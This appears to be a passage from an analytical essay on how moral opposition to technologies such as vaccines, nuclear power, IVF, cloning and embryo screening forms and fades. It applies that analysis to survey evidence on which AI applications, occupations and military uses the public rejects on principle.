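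*Discriminatory attitudes against unvaccinated people during the pandemic* (Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen, 2022) found a similar imbalance in experiments with 15,233 people in 21 countries. Vaccinated people were as hostile to the unvaccinated as people commonly are to immigrants and minorities. Unvaccinated people showed little hostility in return, apart from some negative feeling in Germany and the United States. The researchers thought vaccinated people were angry at the unvaccinated for free-riding, or enjoying the protection others provide without contributing to it. Vaccinated people's hostility was stronger in countries with stronger norms of cooperation, which fits that explanation.

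The moral case for vaccination was therefore mainly about harm and fairness, while the case against compulsion was about liberty, so both sides could see themselves as defending a principle. Willemsen, Serafini and colleagues (2025) report in *Polarization in the COVID‐19 pandemic* that, in their American samples, vaccinated people directed more hate at the unvaccinated than they received from them, while unvaccinated people directed more at the government.

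Mandates probably sharpened this division. *How perceived coercion polarizes unvaccinated people* points out that few people know whether a colleague has had a tetanus shot, but checking vaccination passes at restaurant doors showed who was vaccinated. Henkel, Sprengholz and colleagues (2022), in *The Association Between Vaccination Status Identification and Societal Polarization*, followed 5,305 Germans and Austrians from December 2021, when both countries were debating a general mandate. They found that 82% of unvaccinated people thought the public debate unfair, moralistic and patronizing, compared with 23% of vaccinated people. The unvaccinated had some reason to feel badly treated. When participants divided 100 euros between themselves and a stranger, vaccinated people gave about 48 euros to a vaccinated stranger and 30 to an unvaccinated one. Unvaccinated people gave 46 euros to another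 unvaccinated person and 39 to a vaccinated stranger.

Henkel and his colleagues also asked people later what they had done, which the surveys on genetically modified food did not. In December they asked participants whether they would sign a petition or demonstrate against a mandate, and in February they asked whether they had. Intentions correlated with reported behaviour at 0.55 for petitions and 0.46 for demonstrations. People who were proud of being unvaccinated were more likely to follow through. People who got vaccinated in the following months had tended to identify less with being unvaccinated. So a backlash may depend less on how strongly people hold an opinion than on whether it has become part of their identity.

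Moral pressure may also harden refusal. *Jab My Arm, Not My Morality* surveyed 846 unvaccinated American adults and found that those who felt vaccinated people were judging them as immoral refused vaccination more strongly. The direction of cause is uncertain, because firm refusers may attract more criticism.

The pandemic's emergency measures have ended, but attitudes to older vaccines haven't returned to where they were. The share of people who told Gallup it is extremely or very important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024, and was 72% in October 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*). The decline is greatest among Republicans (Brenan, 2026, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*). Exemptions from school vaccination have reached a record for the fourth year running,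 and parents claim the vast majority of them for nonmedical reasons (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again as exemptions reach record high*).

*One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation, spring 2026) found that 77% of American adults, including majorities in every party, would still require children to be vaccinated to attend school. The share calling childhood vaccines "very safe" was 57%, slightly above the 54% of 2019. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines among supporters of both parties, although about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. Many people who have become less enthusiastic seem to want more choice or a slower schedule and would accept vaccines on those terms, so it would be wrong to conclude that a quarter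 of Americans now hold a sacred value against vaccines.

Party loyalty now makes it harder to interpret these polls as evidence of moral views. In the Harvard poll, the share of Democrats who trusted the health recommendations of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 92% to 34% within a year of a new administration taking over. The drop reflected distrust of the people in charge rather than a new belief that vaccines are wrong.

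### Nuclear power and dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) gives the best-known explanation of why nuclear power frightens people. Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how controllable, new and deadly they seemed. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings which rise and fall together, they found two main dimensions, dread and unknown risk. A hazard is high in dread if it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. It is high in unknown risk if it is new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects.

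Nuclear power was near the extreme on both. When asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed expected deaths. The other groups also cared about the kind of death and who would be exposed.

Dread differs from moral conviction. Someone can be terrified of flying without thinking that pilots do wrong. Slovic's dread dimension includes a moral element, the unfair distribution of risk, but a fairer distribution or a safer reactor could in principle satisfy a person who objects on that ground.

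Few researchers have measured disgust or moral conviction about nuclear power directly. In *Perceived Risk and Tampering with Nature* (2000), Lennart Sjöberg found that people's views on whether a technology interferes with nature or is immoral helped explain how risky they thought it was. De Groot and Steg's *Morality and Nuclear Energy* (2010) surveyed a small Dutch sample and found that people who felt a personal moral obligation were more willing to act for or against nuclear power. Nuclear power was also among the technologies in the 2017 student survey by Royzman and his colleagues, where purity scores predicted absolute opposition. These studies show that some people oppose nuclear power on moral grounds, but they don't establish that most opponents do so mainly for that reason.

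Activists have made two different moral arguments against nuclear power. The first, about survival, is that a nuclear accident or war could be so catastrophic that no amount of electricity would justify the risk. This argument depends on an estimate of the danger, even though it can sound like an absolute rule, so someone who comes to fear climate change more can use the same reasoning to support nuclear power. The scientist James Lovelock did this in 2004, when he called nuclear power the only green solution.

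The other argument is about justice and democracy. The German writer Robert Jungk warned in the 1970s that a state that had to guard plutonium would end up spying on its citizens. Others objected that remote companies and officials imposed the plants on communities that had no say, or that uranium mining harmed the Navajo. Making reactors perfectly safe would not resolve Jungk's objection, though changing how they are owned and governed might resolve some of the others.

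Ordinary people may not have come up with these arguments themselves. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (1993) found that Americans connected nuclear power to their basic values in the way that political elites and the media had framed it. People who followed politics closely were more divided along those lines. Most people would probably not have connected reactors with corporate power if campaigners hadn't explained the link.

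### The German phase-out

Germany is the obvious place to look for sacred-value backlash against nuclear power. In 1975 local farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, which was never built. The Green Party, founded in 1980, grew partly out of such protests, and in 2002 a government that included the Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the reactors in 2010 but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

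Merkel also appointed an ethics commission, whose members included clergy and philosophers. According to its report, some members rejected nuclear power categorically because no one could limit or calculate the damage of a catastrophe, while others wanted to weigh its risks against those of the alternatives. The commission concluded that both positions led to the same policy, because Germany could replace its reactors with less dangerous sources of energy. Since the absolutists and those who compared risks supported the same law, we can't infer from its passage how many Germans held each position.

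Later polling suggests that the absolutists were a minority. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called the closure wrong and 34% called it right. The 34% may include many who would defend the phase-out whatever the consequences, but the poll didn't measure that.

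In Britain, support for nuclear power dipped briefly after Fukushima and then recovered, whereas opposition rose lastingly in Germany and Switzerland. *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015) reports a study of 140 volunteers from the University of Sheffield, run about a month after the accident. The volunteers had to choose a mix of coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports that would meet all of Britain's electricity demand, with no more than half coming from any one source. They chose about as much nuclear power as a separate group had chosen a year earlier.

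Supporters kept their view by stressing that Britain needed the electricity. Earlier research cited by Jones and his colleagues called this attitude "reluctant acceptance", meaning that people put up with nuclear power because climate change or blackouts worried them more. The sample was small and unusually concerned about the climate, but the task helps distinguish dislike of nuclear power from a sacred value against it, because someone with such a value would set nuclear power's share to zero and burn more gas.

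Even in Japan, people weighed consequences soon after living through the disaster. Park, Bain and Kusumi (2015), in *Nuclear Power and Japan's Collective Future*, asked 125 students, between 6 and 13 months after the accident, to imagine Japan in 2040 with either more reactors or none. The students thought expansion would make the country richer but less caring. Their support for expansion depended strongly on whether they expected it to improve the economy and reduce problems such as poverty, and only weakly on how dangerous they thought nuclear power was. Expecting it to make people less caring did not predict their support.

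American opinion has recovered too. In 2016 Gallup found for the first time that a majority, 54%, opposed nuclear energy, but 61% favoured it by 2025. *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026) reports a further increase. In *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey of 1,133 people by the climate nonprofit ecoAmerica, 72% supported turning old coal plants into nuclear ones, with little difference between parties. The question mentioned cleaner and more reliable energy, which will have raised the figure. Worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, and cost is now a main concern.

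Most of this evidence suggests that fear drove opposition to nuclear power. Approval fell after accidents and rose when electricity became expensive or climate change seemed the greater danger, as one would expect if people were comparing risks. A smaller group seems to reject nuclear power on principle, and for decades it was organised well enough to turn a frightened majority into a political force.

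### From test-tube babies to ordinary medicine

In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. Prominent critics objected to it before anyone had been born this way. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued in 1972 that it was an unethical experiment on a future child who could not consent to the risk. Others feared that laboratories would manufacture children, or thought that conception should happen only through sex between husband and wife. A 1969 Harris poll found that a majority of Americans believed the technique was against God's will.

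Louise Brown was born healthy in England on 25 July 1978. The following month, Gallup found that about 60% of Americans favoured in vitro fertilisation and just over a quarter opposed it. More than half said they would be willing to use it if they couldn't otherwise have a child. The poll questions in 1969 and 1978 differed, so we can't say exactly how many people changed their minds or whether the birth was the reason. But the objection that the child might be damaged had lost much of its force.

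Acceptance continued to grow as IVF became common, and more than ten million people have now been born through it. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether using IVF was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. 12% called it wrong, 33% called it acceptable, and 46% said it was not a moral issue. For nearly half the population, then, IVF had undergone what Rozin called amoralization. In 2024, when Gallup offered only the first two options, 82% called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong.

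Some of the moral opposition shifted to the destruction of spare embryos. IVF usually produces more embryos than a couple needs, and in the same Gallup survey 49% thought destroying them acceptable while 43% thought it wrong. The Catholic Church has never accepted IVF. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. Within three weeks the state's conservative legislature passed a law to protect the clinics. Many legislators opposed abortion, but they were hearing from patients whose treatment had stopped halfway.

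### Cloning and embryo scoring

Unlike IVF, reproductive cloning, in which a child would have nearly the same genes as an existing person, did not become morally accepted. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. A CNN/Time poll soon afterwards found that about three-quarters of Americans thought human cloning was against God's will. People had made much the same complaint about IVF in 1969, so a forecaster who relied on that complaint would have made the same prediction for both.

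With human cloning, opinion hardly moved. Gallup found in 2001 that 88% of Americans considered it morally wrong, and the figure was still above 80% two decades later. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning. The bioethicist Leon Kass had opposed IVF in the early 1970s and later accepted it for married couples, but in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) he argued that revulsion at cloning expressed a wisdom that people could not fully put into words.

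The difference may have causes other than repugnance. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried that with human embryos would be reckless whether or not cloning itself is wrong. Someone who calls cloning wrong in a poll may be thinking of the failures, and Gallup didn't ask whether a safe version would be acceptable. The early bans may also have helped keep cloning forbidden, by preventing the birth of healthy cloned children who might have changed people's minds.

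The dispute over polygenic embryo screening is newer and still unresolved. A clinic tests the embryos from an IVF cycle, adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and estimates each embryo's chance of developing a disease or having a trait such as high intelligence. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer.

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked more than 6,000 Americans which methods they would use to raise their child's chance of attending a top college if each were free and safe. About 38% said they would probably use embryo screening, compared with 28% for editing the embryo's genes and 68% for a course to prepare for the college entrance test. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that 77% of Americans approved of screening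 for physical illness and 72% for psychiatric conditions, but only 36% for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits such as height.

The laboratory procedure for embryo selection is the same in every case, so people who approve of one use and reject another are judging what parents use it for rather than the technique itself. The quarter or so who do not approve even for illness presumably include some who oppose embryo selection for any purpose, but they also include people who are unsure or doubt that the predictions work.

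### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain why opposition fades or lasts.

| Case | Visible beneficiaries | Familiarity | Triggering event | Organised opponents | Substitutes | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Few, because nobody sees the illness that didn't happen | High | Autism claim of 1998, COVID-19 mandates | Yes | None as effective | Returned |
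| Nuclear power | Everyone who uses the electricity, but no one in particular | Moderate | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Strong, especially in Germany | Fossil fuels, later wind and solar | Rose, then fell |
| IVF | Parents and their children | High | No comparable accident | Mainly religious | Adoption, donated sperm or eggs | Mostly faded |
| Reproductive cloning | None | None | Dolly | Religious groups and many scientists | IVF and donors | Lasted |
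| Polygenic screening | Few so far | Low | None so far | Some | IVF without scoring | Undecided |

Visible beneficiaries seem to make the most difference. Opponents of IVF have to explain to parents why their child should not have been born, and few people want to do that. Vaccines have saved far more lives than IVF has created, but parents can't see the illnesses that vaccines prevented in their own children. They can easily see a child fall ill the week after an injection, whether or not the injection was responsible.

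Familiarity only partly explains why moral opposition to a technology fades. It fits IVF and cloning, but opposition to vaccines grew again after they had been familiar for generations. Familiarity may protect a technology only until a government changes the terms on which people receive it, as governments did with COVID-19 vaccination passes.

Fukushima helped to end nuclear power in Germany but barely affected opinion in Britain, so an accident does not determine the outcome either. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement with an argument ready and a party to make it in parliament, and Germans believed they could do without the reactors. Politicians from Britain's main parties supported nuclear power, and the public mostly accepted that the country needed it.

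Moral opposition to a technology is easier to sustain when people have a substitute for it. Germans could oppose nuclear power at little personal expense while Russian gas was cheap, and many stopped opposing it when gas became expensive. Infertile couples who want a child genetically related to both of them usually have no alternative to IVF. Almost everyone who wants a child has an option other than cloning, so hardly anyone has a reason to campaign for cloning.

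This comparison explains outcomes that were already known, and five features are more than enough to fit five cases. Religion, or whether a technology touches the human body, could explain the same outcomes equally well. The features are best treated as guesses to test on other technologies.

### Technologies that people stopped objecting to

A worse problem with learning from these histories is that researchers study vaccines, nuclear power and cloning because people fought over them. We can use the cases to see how a moral dispute develops, but not to estimate how often one will occur.

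Suppose that 100 new technologies disgust people when they first appear, and that ten of them become lasting moral disputes. If historians write only about those ten, their readers will find early disgust in every case and might conclude that disgust predicts a lasting dispute, although the chance is only one in ten. Estimating that chance properly would require listing new technologies before their outcomes are known, and counting those that never cause a lasting dispute.

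Some moral controversies have largely been forgotten. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought life insurance put a price on human life, which is close to what Tetlock calls a taboo trade-off. *Human Values and the Market* (Zelizer, 1978) describes how the industry gradually presented a policy as a way to provide for one's family, until a responsible father was expected to have one. Attitudes to cremation changed similarly in the West. The Catholic Church forbade it in 1886 and lifted the ban in 1963, and more than half of Americans who die are now cremated. In 1948, a commission appointed by the Archbishop of Canterbury recommended making donor insemination a crime, but British clinics now offer it routinely, with little protest outside some religious groups.

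Accounts of early revulsion can be misleading. In the 1980s, the historian A. D. Farr searched for clergymen who had condemned pain relief in childbirth because Genesis says women must suffer. He found hardly any, though the story is often repeated. James Young Simpson, who introduced chloroform for childbirth in 1847, did publish a reply to religious objections, but Farr concluded that Simpson was mostly answering critics he expected to have.

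## How much opposition to AI is moral rather than practical?

Historians mostly study the technologies that people fought over, but researchers can ask about many uses of AI before anyone knows which ones will cause a lasting dispute. Recent surveys have covered 940 occupations, six military uses, and products such as chatbots and romantic companions. All of them found that people reject some uses much more firmly than others, but none found that the public rejects AI in general. This leaves open whether the objectors oppose AI itself or only machines doing those particular things.

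### How many people oppose AI absolutely?

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Yoel Inbar and their colleagues applied the methods of the GM food surveys to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper they have revised several times. Inbar also helped run the food surveys.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI attracted about as much of it as GM food and vaccines, ranking above both. Another version of the paper reports that moral language about AI surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

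Headlines are a rough guide to what readers think. A story about students who cheat with ChatGPT will contain moral language, but a reader can condemn the cheating without condemning the chatbot. Still, it is striking that headlines about AI were as moralized as those about vaccines, because the period studied included the pandemic, when people argued bitterly about vaccines.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, including generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the application. Most opponents gave the absolute answer on all three tests from the GM food surveys (consequences, quantity and universalism).

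Absolute opponents of AI applications are a minority of the public, even if they are a majority of opponents. If 71% of the opponents of each application were absolute, the share that Scott and her colleagues found for GM food, absolute opponents would make up about 31% of the public for the least popular application and about 4% for the most popular one. For GM food they made up 46%. Even if every opponent were absolute, they would still be a minority for every AI application in the study. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the paper, writes in his preface to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that the moralizers are a minority "despite how loud they are".

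Opponents are also firmer about some uses than others. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of generated art, AI companionship and legal AI opposed them regardless of the risks and benefits, but this was not true of opponents of a fourth application, presumably chatbots. People who dislike chatbots may therefore have practical objections that a better chatbot would resolve.

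People who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for opposing it. In the early version, the researchers interpreted their results as showing that the moral attitude comes first and people rationalize it afterwards. That may well be true of some people. But absolute opponents of GM food also wrote mostly about harm and risk when Cusimano and his colleagues let them use their own words, and Gray and Schein would say these concerns were sincere. Someone who objects to AI's water use, then its mistakes, then lost jobs, as a friend answers each point, may be rationalizing or may simply have three objections.

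### What does a single factor mean?

The paper's boldest claim is that a single latent factor best explains people's moral attitudes to the different AI applications. A latent factor is something researchers cannot observe directly but infer from correlations between answers. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, so a teacher may infer a general mathematical ability that no single exam measures.

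To look for such a factor, researchers compare structural equation models, each of which represents a guess about what shapes people's answers. One model might give each application its own factor, so that a person's answers about generated art correlate with each other but reveal little about her view of legal AI. Another might use a single factor to explain her answers about every application. Each model implies a certain pattern of correlations, and researchers prefer the model whose pattern is closest to the data, after allowing for its complexity. In this case the single-factor model did best.

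People may still object more to some applications than to others. Suppose three people rate how wrong two applications are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Person | Romantic companions | Legal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 |
| Cara | 3 | 1 |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between Ana, Ben and Cara. Yet all three think companions are worse than legal tools, and the correlation would be the same if that gap doubled or disappeared. So a single factor is compatible with opposition of 6% to one application and 44% to another.

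Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues interpret the factor as a generalized moral sentiment about AI, but it could also be a general attitude that is only partly moral. People who distrust AI companies, for example, will tend to give similar answers about art generators and legal tools, whether or not they think AI is wrong in itself. The single factor counts against the idea that people weigh the risks and benefits of each application separately, but they could still have weighed those of AI as a whole.

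The way people answer surveys may contribute too, since participants who tend to agree with strongly worded statements would do so across applications. Some people may also tend to take absolute positions on any new technology, as the 2017 student survey by Royzman and his colleagues suggested. A factor also cannot show that the moral attitude came before the practical reasons, because people gave both at about the same time.

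A single factor can also leave a lot unexplained. For example, the figures from Kodapanakkal and her colleagues' survey on large-scale data collection imply a correlation of only about 0.3 between people's ratings of any two uses. That could be enough to make a single factor the best summary of the data, but a guess about someone's view of police databases based on their view of medical ones would often be wrong.

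### Which jobs do people want to keep human?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School compared AI uses on a much larger scale. For *Performance or Principle* (2025), they surveyed 2,357 American adults whose demographics matched the census. They tried to separate people who object to AI because it performs badly from people who object on principle.

In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated ten occupations picked at random from a list of 940, and each occupation received about 25 ratings. Participants read a standard description of each job and said whether AI should help workers with its core tasks, and whether AI should take over those tasks completely. They answered first for AI's current capabilities, and then for an imagined AI that could outperform humans at the job for much less money.

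A majority supported full automation in 30% of occupations with AI as it was, and in 58% with an imagined AI. Support for AI as an assistant was already almost universal, at 94–96%, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a summary from the Poznań University of Economics and Business.

The jump from 30% to 58% suggests that much of the resistance is like Nora's and would fade as the technology improved. But Friis and Riley counted the occupations in which support passed 50%, so an occupation that went from 49% to 51% counts as much as one that went from 20% to 80%. The jump therefore doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

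Participants also completed a seven-item scale of moral repugnance for each occupation. One item was "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Another was about whether they would feel betrayed if they discovered someone using AI in the job. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on Alvin Roth's blog, lists some of the highest- and lowest-scoring occupations.

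| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Friis and Riley called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average rating lay above the midpoint of 4. They concluded that about 12% of occupations, or a little over 110, are off-limits however good AI becomes. This figure depends partly on the size of the survey. Each occupation received about 25 ratings, so the confidence intervals are wide and an occupation must average well above 4 to qualify. With a larger survey, the intervals would be narrower, and more occupations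 would probably count as clearly repugnant to automate and more as clearly acceptable.

The 12% is not a share of people, and not everyone who finds a use repugnant is an absolute opponent. Tom would agree with both of the items above. Iris might feel betrayed if her therapist turned out to be a program, but she would still allow AI therapy if it prevented suicides. An average over seven items cannot distinguish Tom from Iris, so a score of 5.64 for therapists shows strong moral feeling but not how many people would refuse any exception.

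Some of the scores may not reflect moral feeling at all. People aren't shocked when a machine outruns a sprinter, since cars have done it for more than a century, but entering a machine in a race would defeat the purpose of the race. People may want athletes to be human simply because they want to watch humans.

Participants had to imagine an AI that outperforms a priest, but a believer may reject that premise on the grounds that no machine can perform a sacrament, however eloquent its sermons. Someone who thinks that therapy works because another person understands you could say the same about therapists. These people believe that an AI cannot do the job well because it is a machine, so it is hard to say whether their objection concerns principle or performance.

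Performance and principle also don't explain all the opposition. In 42% of occupations, most people still opposed or did not support automation when AI was better and cheaper. Even if these include all the repugnant occupations, about 30% of occupations remain unexplained. Some participants probably didn't believe in the imagined AI. Others may have worried about the workers it would replace. That worry grows as the technology improves, because a better and cheaper machine is a greater threat to their jobs. But it is still a worry about consequences, and a good enough plan for the workers could settle it.

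Friis and Riley also compared what people find acceptable with what AI can do, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* gives examples of where the two differ. School psychologists fall into a "moral friction zone", where AI can do much of the work but people find its use repugnant. Cashiers fall into a "latent zone", where people would accept automation but the technology is not yet good enough. A school district that replaced its psychologists with software should therefore expect strong opposition from parents, while a shop that automated its tills well should expect little moral protest, though customers might still complain.

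Fraud examiners are also in the friction zone, even though their job involves no care or spiritual guidance. Like administrative law judges, they help decide whether someone has broken the rules, and people may feel that only a human should accuse them of that.

These zones will shift as AI improves. Friis and Riley published the paper in October 2025, so the "current capabilities" in their survey are out of date. Asking the same questions again would be a better test of whether most resistance is about performance than asking people to imagine future AI. If it is, a majority should by now support automation in clearly more than 30% of occupations.

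Public resistance to AI would not protect all workers equally. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and have higher shares of White and female workers. They warn that this resistance could therefore increase economic and racial inequality while somewhat reducing gender inequality.

### Does opposition to killer robots spread?

Philosophers and campaigners have argued for years that no machine should decide to kill a person. If moral opposition to one use of AI tends to spread, people who hold this view should also be wary of other military uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Killer Robots* with 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. In January 2026, participants rated how appropriate six uses were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses differed in whether they involved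 lethal force and in how much control the AI had.

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identify possible targets for air strikes |
| Recommends, with a human in charge | Recommend evacuation routes | Suggest ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units |

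Participants also rated their agreement with three statements: that machines should never decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons break basic ethical rules, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers combined the answers into a measure of principled opposition.

Principled opposition to killer robots hardly spread to other uses of AI. Its standardized coefficient was -0.02 for the six uses together, which is indistinguishable from zero, and -0.17 for the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Principled opponents were even slightly more favourable than others to the non-lethal uses, with a coefficient of 0.04. So a typical person who thinks killer robots are immoral has no objection to an AI that studies satellite pictures. Jungherr and his colleagues had not planned the separate analysis of the autonomous system, so that result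 deserves a little more caution than the main one.

People's general view of AI mattered much more than principled opposition. Those who thought AI would benefit society, for instance by helping the economy or governments' crisis management, were far more favourable to its military use, with a coefficient of 0.63 for the six uses together. Even for the autonomous lethal system, this belief was about four times as strong a predictor as principled opposition. People more willing to accept military force in general were also more favourable.

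The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the other eight countries, the average rating leaned towards appropriate. The question described a defence system, and people would probably have rated a machine that attacks more harshly.

People who worry about AI were slightly more in favour of its military use, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. Perhaps they think that if AI is powerful and dangerous, their own country should have it too. Or perhaps people who expect large risks from AI think it matters, and so expect large benefits as well. Either way, worrying about AI is different from wanting to ban it.

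The three statements measure moral conviction better than they measure absolute opposition. One contains the word "never", but none mentions benefits, so someone could agree with all three and still accept an autonomous system that was the only way to protect a city from missiles. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people's opposition to autonomous weapons depended on how well the weapons worked. The survey also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, where the question is less hypothetical.

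### Do people object to AI, or to particular uses?

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found a general attitude, while the other two teams found large differences between uses. These findings can both be right, because the working paper's factor describes how people differ, while the occupation scores describe how uses differ. In the example above, Ben is more critical of AI than Cara is, whatever the application, so he objects more readily. But whether he objects depends on the use. He would probably vote against romantic companions, which he rates 5, but not against legal tools, which he rates 3.

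The two studies differ on which part of the attitude is moral. In the working paper, the general part is moral and the practical reasons vary. In the military study, the strongest general influence was a practical belief that AI is beneficial, and the moral objection applied to one particular act. The difference arises partly because Jungherr and his colleagues asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general but not whether AI in general is wrong. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same people whether AI is useful, whether it is wrong, and whether a particular use is wrong, then test which of the first two answers better predicts the third.

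Judging by their content, many of the objections seem to have little to do with AI as such. Someone very enthusiastic about AI can still hold that only humans should decide to kill, because that principle is about killing. Someone who thinks a small child needs a loving adult would presumably object just as much to a mechanical nursery with no AI in it.

People also draw lines between acceptable and unacceptable uses of generative AI within a single job, as academics and communications professionals did in interviews by Downes and colleagues. A marketer would let AI extend an existing promotional image but not create a whole show poster, because that would take away "the integrity of art itself". An academic would ask AI for the key points of a lecture but not to write the lecture, because the result would not be her own contribution. These are moral rules about honesty and authorship, and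 someone who thought AI itself was wrong would have no reason to draw such lines.

A fairly small group of people seem to object to AI itself, and a much larger and changing group object to particular uses. A person's general attitude to AI probably matters most at the extremes. Someone who thinks all AI is wrong will oppose a new product as soon as it appears, but her opposition doesn't help predict which product the rest of the public will reject. To predict that, a forecaster needs to know what makes some uses seem worse than others. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) tries to explain this with five perceived qualities.

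### Do people act on absolute answers?

People who tell a researcher that a product should be illegal whatever its benefits don't have to give up a cure or a salary, and they may enjoy taking a stand. Surveys of GM food gave good reason to doubt such answers, since many absolute opponents made exceptions when researchers pressed them. The answers about occupations and weapons are open to the same doubt, because participants only had to imagine the AI and its benefits.

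Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues also tested whether moralizing AI predicted how much people used it. They invited participants from two of their surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI was optional and to their advantage. Those who had moralized AI more in the earlier survey used it less. An increase of one standard deviation in moralization was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use.

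A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the average moralizes AI more than about 84% of people do. Suppose the average participant used AI in 50 out of 100 cases. A person one standard deviation higher would use it in 29, and a person two standard deviations higher in about 17, if use falls by the same proportion at each step.

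This large difference answers the crudest version of the objection, that people who moralize AI are merely talking, because they passed up a benefit they could have taken. The delay makes the result more convincing, since someone who has just condemned AI in a questionnaire may avoid it ten minutes later to look consistent, but few people remember what they told a survey a year and a half ago. By comparison, when Henkel and his colleagues followed up opponents and supporters of vaccine mandates, they had to rely on people's own reports of what they had done.

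But the grading task measured participants' reluctance to use AI themselves, whereas absolute opposition is a demand that nobody use it. Someone who used AI in the task may still want it banned, and someone who avoided it may be happy for other people to use it, just as many vegetarians don't want meat banned.

The 42% figure is also an average effect across a scale of moral objection. People with the strongest objections would not have used AI at all if they were following an absolute rule, so a steady decline across the scale looks more like growing reluctance. Some participants may well have refused completely, but the average does not show how many.

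The result also doesn't prove that moral feeling caused the reluctance. People who think AI is wrong probably also trust it less and have less practice with it, and either would make them slower to use it. Grading may also raise its own moral question, because some people think that anyone whose work is judged deserves a human reader. They might avoid AI for grading but willingly use it to plan a holiday.

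A stricter experiment would raise the reward for using AI in steps, from a few cents to an amount that most people would find hard to turn down. Participants who were merely reluctant would eventually accept. The researchers could then distinguish Iris from Tom by offering a donation to a hospital instead of cash, since Iris might accept for a good cause what she would refuse for money. Only people who still refused would be acting as absolute opponents say they would, and even they might not sign a petition to stop others from using AI.

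## Why do AI companions and romantic partners provoke moral objection?

People use AI companions for friendship, comfort, romance and sex, and the public judges these uses very differently. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate the acceptability of 100 uses of AI from 1 to 7. Participants also ticked which qualities, such as "risky" or "unnatural", applied to each use. The table shows five of the uses, with the share of participants who ticked each quality.

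| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with a robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% |
| Sex with a robot | 1.99 | 33% | 23% | 23% | 94% |
| Romance by voice or text | 2.11 | 46% | 23% | 19% | 91% |
| An AI psychologist as main mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 4% | 42% |
| Emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 4% | 58% |

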